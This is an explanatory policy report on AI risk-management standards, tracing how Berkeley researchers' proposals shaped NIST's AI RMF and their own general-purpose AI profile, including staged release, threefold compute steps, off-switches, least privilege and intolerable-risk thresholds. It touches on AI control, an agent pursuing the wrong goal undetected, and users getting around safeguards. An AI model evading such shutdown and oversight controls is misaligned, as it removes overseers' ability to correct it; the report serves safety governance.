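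The Future of Life Institute also sent comments on the initial draft. The Berkeley group's list of ways in which harm can build up across society draws on those comments and on remarks that the institute's Richard Mallah made at a NIST workshop in March 2022. Any similar idea in NIST's text could have come from either organisation, or from a conversation that both took part in. According to *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on NIST's website, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months.

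The technology consultancy Avanade, whose priorities differed from the Berkeley group's, annotated both drafts, and some of its objections also match later changes. It questioned the phrases "new markets" and "proxy development" in NIST's account of the benefits of Map, and neither is in version 1.0. Beside the paragraph that contains the instruction to stop, Avanade's reviewer noted that "Prioritization comes from risk measurement, not risk tolerance". NIST then moved the paragraph from the section on risk tolerance to one on risk prioritisation. Such matches are not enough to prove that Avanade influenced where the paragraph went, or that the Berkeley group influenced NIST's decision to keep it.

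Avanade mostly wanted clearer concepts and a framework that working risk managers could use, and it did not mention catastrophe in its notes. It asked how a company should compare the risk of inaccurate financial reporting with the risk of unfairly denying someone a loan. It also suggested acknowledging that a company may take on more risk to pursue a business goal.

One of Avanade's objections nevertheless applies to the Berkeley proposals. Avanade pointed out that companies design their enterprise risk programmes to find risks to the company, so adding AI to an existing risk register would probably lead them to ignore harm to people and society. The Berkeley guidance relies on the same registers. It tells companies to record harm to society too, but the staff who maintain the registers would have to change what they count as a risk.

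### What the text is worth during a revision

NIST is now rewriting the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In the core of version 1.0, the clearest target is Govern 3, on diversity and inclusion in the workforce. Catastrophic risk is not on the list, and the instruction to stop does not concern any of the three subjects. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revised version as in progress.

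NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework, and the paper's citation will then need a place in whatever replaces Map 5.1. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Failure across critical infrastructure was the first of the paper's catastrophic-risk factors, so a profile for infrastructure operators would be a natural place for guidance on that risk.

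NIST's vocabulary is changing too. In a November 2026 bulletin, NIST (2026) announced a draft "Super Intelligence (SI)" report on attacks against machine learning systems. A month earlier, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) had listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as a field of technology risk.

NIST appears to be using "superintelligence" as a new name for the systems it already covered. The keywords that Hamin (2026) gives for the draft report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* include "artificial intelligence", "large language model" and "chatbot". The new term doesn't seem to mean that NIST has turned to extreme risks, although AI safety researchers usually use it for systems far more capable than people.

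Barrett and colleagues had expected voluntary guidance to gain force when courts, insurers and legislators took it up. Texas legislators did so in the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act protects some companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised risk management framework.

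This supports the general argument, because a legislature has given companies a legal reason to follow NIST's voluntary guidance. The law does much less to address the paper's particular concern. A company can choose a different framework, and because the law refers to the most recent version, NIST's revisions can change what the defence requires. The law also deals mainly with deliberate wrongs, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. If an accidental fault in one model stopped 100 essential services on the same day, the developer would probably not have violated the act, so it would not need to show that it had followed NIST's guidance.

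## From a proposed profile for general-purpose AI to the Berkeley profile

The text that Barrett and colleagues proposed for version 1.0 left out most of what they wanted from developers of the largest models. They asked NIST to cover those developers later in a separate profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks and that other companies build applications on. NIST published a related profile for generative AI in 2024, after the Berkeley group had written its own profile.

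### Stricter guidance for a few developers

Part of the argument for a separate profile was cost. Frequent, long-range risk assessments make sense for a model that thousands of products depend on, but not for a program that sorts parcels. Barrett and colleagues thought that most AI systems would clearly belong to one of three groups:

- A few large, cutting-edge general-purpose models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Their developers would do most of the work and bear most of the cost.
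- Narrow applications that run on such a model. A few parts of the profile would apply to them, at little cost.
- Small or stand-alone systems with a narrow purpose. The profile would not apply to them.

This sorting depends on how general a system is, not on how much harm it could do. A stand-alone program that runs a chemical plant would fall outside the profile, although the AI RMF would still apply. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that models that are not general-purpose could also cause large-scale harm.

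They also proposed dividing the work between a model's developer and the companies that build on the model, with each task going to whoever had substantially more information and capability for it. The developer would handle risks that arise early in development, forbid high-stakes misuses and tell its customers what they need to know. A customer would examine its own setting and users, and ask the developer for any further information it needed.

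This rule works well when one side clearly knows more. But when a developer's model supports 100 essential services, only the developer has the full list of customers, and only the ambulance service knows whether its dispatchers can still work by hand. Neither is clearly better placed to plan for all the services failing at once, so the rule could leave that planning to nobody.

The paper's sample controls for the largest models include:

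- **Staged release.** The developer gives access in phases, or through an online interface that lets customers use the model without having a copy, and watches for misuse.
- **Unacceptable-risk thresholds.** The developer decides in advance which risks would rule out a system. For example, it might refuse to build an agent that could physically hurt people if there is a substantial chance that the agent has the wrong goal and nobody can reliably prevent or detect this.
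- **Off-switches for data centres.** The developer installs them before deployment, or even before training.
- **No open-ended learning with live web access.** The developer can also stop a model from filling in web forms or sending data to websites.
- **Least privilege.** The system gets only the information, communication channels and actions that it needs.
- **Small increases in training compute.** Compute is the computing power that goes into training a model.

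Barrett and colleagues described these as illustrative examples and began most of them with "consider". Some were already in use, and the paper cites as precedents OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and its offering of GPT-3 through an online interface.

### Raising compute in small steps

Developers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do or how it will fail. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggested that developers increase training compute by a factor of at most three at each step and test the model after each increase. Testers would then have a chance to notice a dangerous ability while it was still weak.

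A hundredfold increase in compute takes five steps, because four threefold steps give only an 81-fold increase. A developer whose last model took 1 unit of compute could train models with 3, 9, 27, 81 and finally 100 units.

On that schedule, the four intermediate models use 120 units of compute, more than the final model. Working backwards from 100 and dividing by three each time uses much less. The intermediate models then take about 1.2, 3.7, 11 and 33 units, or 49 in all. However large the overall increase, intermediate models planned this way never use more than half as much compute as the final model, since 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on adds up to 1/2. The delay may matter more than the extra compute to a company racing its competitors. If each round of tests takes a month, the rule adds four months before the final model.

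Barrett and colleagues gave the factor of three as an example and did not derive it. They also did not specify whether each step has to be a separate model or could be a pause in one long training run. Pauses would use less compute, but a large model partway through training may behave differently from a smaller finished one.

They asked for especially thorough tests after a step that at least triples compute, or at least doubles either the data or the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns). Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. Doubling only the data roughly doubles compute, which is within the threefold limit but still calls for thorough tests. Doubling both roughly quadruples compute, which exceeds the limit.

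The rule does not count improvements in training methods. If a developer found a much more efficient method, it could produce a far more capable model with no extra compute, and this would not qualify as a step under the rule.

### The profile the Berkeley group wrote

Barrett and colleagues said in 2022 that they might draft some of this guidance themselves. They published version 1.0 of their profile in 2023 and version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), in January 2025. All four 2022 authors worked on it with four new colleagues. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* described version 1.1 as the first annual update. The group also posted it on arXiv on 30 June 2025 as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025). Version 1.1 appears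 to be the latest.

In February 2026, Berkeley's cybersecurity centre, CLTC, published a 67-page companion to the main profile, covering AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Its authors thought guidance centred on models could not adequately address the risks of agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Version 1.1 of the main profile had shifted its focus from whole systems to the models inside them and left agents for later.

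The main profile is for developers of the largest models, including those who publish their models openly and those who build models only for research or internal use. Companies that build on the models, evaluators and regulators can use parts of it too. It has guidance for subcategories across all four functions of the AI RMF, and the authors chose nine steps as the minimum. One is to review the other eight before any major decision on whether to proceed, under Manage 1.1. The rest come largely from the 2022 paper:

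| Minimum step | AI RMF subcategory | Part of the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Take on the risk work that the organisation is able to do | Govern 2.1 | Proposed profile |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 | Proposed profile |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts, including on rights | Map 1.1 | Guidance for version 1.0 |
| Identify possible severe or catastrophic impacts | Map 5.1 | Guidance for version 1.0 |
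| Use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 | Both |
| Track important risks that nobody can measure yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Guidance for version 1.0 |
| Apply controls such as small training steps and independent audits | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Proposed profile |
| Report risks inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 | Guidance for version 1.0 |

The profile kept the compute rule's factor of three but made the wording firmer. In 2022 the group asked developers to "consider" taking small steps and testing after each one, and by 2025 it told them to do both. The group also responded to other researchers' finding that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models show up gradually in smaller ones if testers use a different measure. Barrett and colleagues took this as a reason to test the smaller models, which may show early signs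 of those abilities.

The group also dropped "consider" from the instruction on unacceptable-risk thresholds. They extended the instruction to cover significant and severe outcomes as well as catastrophic ones, and added NIST's instruction to stop where catastrophic risks are present. For models that may have unknown abilities, they suggested a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold.

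They expanded staged release to deal with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and a developer cannot take them back after publishing them. The group therefore recommended that developers of cutting-edge models start with restricted access and publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and they have enough confidence in their risk management. It did not specify how much time or confidence would be enough.

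The new rule on responsibility is better than the old one. An organisation should now take on a task if it can do something constructive about it, even when others could do as much. Both the developer and the ambulance service would have to plan for all 100 services failing at once.

The guidance on live web access, least privilege and the off-switch still begins with "consider". The off-switch item is now a broader suggestion to prepare for an emergency shutdown. For example, developers who rent computers could have a direct line to the data centre's operator, who could physically shut the machines down on request.

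### Rating models from public documents

In 2022 the authors discussed user testing but reported no results. For version 1.0 of the profile, they tried the guidance on four released models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) explains that they rated how far each developer had fulfilled the guidance as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. They gave their reasons in an appendix to the profile. For version 1.1 they tested newer models and put the results in a separate document.

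The authors used only public information and applied the guidance after the models were finished, and they acknowledged that both facts limited the tests. A developer that did careful work but published little could get a worse rating than one that did less and described it well. They also wrote the steps and assigned the ratings themselves, so the tests cannot show whether an independent auditor would agree with them.

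The tests show that outsiders can apply the steps to real models and give reasons for each rating, which is useful to a regulator or a customer. They don't show whether a development team could follow the steps while training a model, or whether doing so reduces harm.

More than 100 people gave feedback on version 1.0, and organisations that develop large models were among those who commented on drafts. This feedback is evidence of interest in the profile, but not that anyone has used it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the profile in a catalogue of AI tools and invites users to describe their experience. The entry, OECD's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, has no use cases. Companies may have used the profile without reporting it, so the lack of use cases is only weak evidence that nobody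 has.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST released its own profile, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It covers twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, with more than 200 suggested actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Like the profile that Barrett and colleagues requested, it applies across industries and follows the four functions of the AI RMF.

Generative AI includes any system that produces content such as text or images, even products with modest capabilities, whereas the 2022 proposal was aimed at a few very capable models, whatever they produce. In practice the two categories overlap heavily, because the leading general-purpose models are also generative.

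Several of NIST's actions match requests in the paper. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for approving deployment, consider staged release, and plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. It also suggests regular checks on whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

NIST's wording on unacceptable risk is also clearer in one respect. The instruction to stop in version 1.0 of the AI RMF applies where catastrophic risks "are present". In AI 600-1, unacceptable risk includes cases where "large-scale risks could occur", so a company does not have to wait until disaster is close before stopping. NIST suggests mitigating, transferring or avoiding risks above an organisation's tolerance, and does not list accepting them as an option.

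NIST gave less attention to training. The Berkeley group placed its controls on training steps, web access and shutdown under Manage 1.3 and 2.4. The NIST actions the group quotes there deal with release, incidents and deactivation, and none of them limits how a developer trains a model. The group added many of NIST's actions to version 1.1 of its profile, so on these points NIST influenced Berkeley rather than the reverse.

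### Where to set the thresholds

Neither profile specifies how much risk is too much. In February 2025, a CLTC team that included Jessica Newman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, addressed that question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed thresholds in eight areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. The first draft had concentrated on dangerous capabilities and malicious use. The team added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination, after workshops and a review of new policies.

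For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" loosely, as more than merely detectable. They recommend acting at this level instead of waiting for a severe increase in risk, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities. For models with open weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also advise developers not to count safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can often get around the safeguards.

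Developers also need a margin for uncertainty in test results. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a 30-point rise in how often novices complete a dangerous task with the model's help. A trial finds an average rise of 20 points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 35. The model passes if the developer compares the average with the limit, but fails if the developer uses the top of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval includes the limit.

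They also warn against comparing each new model only with its predecessors. Their example is a 10% improvement on one measure, which testers might detect but not consider significant. If every release were 10% better than the last and each passed because the change seemed insignificant, the tenth would be 2.6 times as capable as the original model. Using a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a web search, avoids this problem.

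The recommendations are not yet rules that a developer could apply. Raman and colleagues chose not to set explicit red lines, and their examples of more precise thresholds use placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers. They also wrote that crossing some thresholds might call for more risk management instead of a halt. That makes sense for a threshold with a safety margin, but a company under pressure to release a model could argue that this allows it to go ahead.

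### Parallels in developers' practice

Developers have since taken up ideas similar to some of the 2022 controls. Raman and colleagues recount that 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies' published safety frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. The 2022 paper's example of a threshold combined an agent's ability to hurt people with the chance that it has the wrong goal.

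Staged release has also continued. Grok-1 was released in stages before its weights were published, although Barrett and colleagues did not know what safety tests its developer, xAI, had run first.

These parallels are not evidence that the Berkeley proposals influenced the companies. The group had taken the idea of staged release from OpenAI's practice.

### Voluntary guidance and mandatory standards

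One objection to the Berkeley profile is that developers can ignore it. The companies with the most to gain from a fast release also decide whether to follow the guidance and whether they have done enough.

Barrett and colleagues largely agree. In their 2023 article, they wrote that the turmoil in OpenAI's leadership that year showed how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives. They wanted standards for general-purpose models to become mandatory, with regulators who have the authority and money to enforce them. They saw their profile as a contribution to writing those standards.

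Later work from CLTC makes the same case for thresholds. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had crossed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had defined the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and chosen the response. They pointed out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

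Making the profile mandatory would first require someone to settle the numbers and waiting periods that the Berkeley group left open. A regulator could check whether a developer had more than tripled its training compute in one step, but it would struggle to enforce a duty to wait a "sufficient" time before publishing a model's weights.
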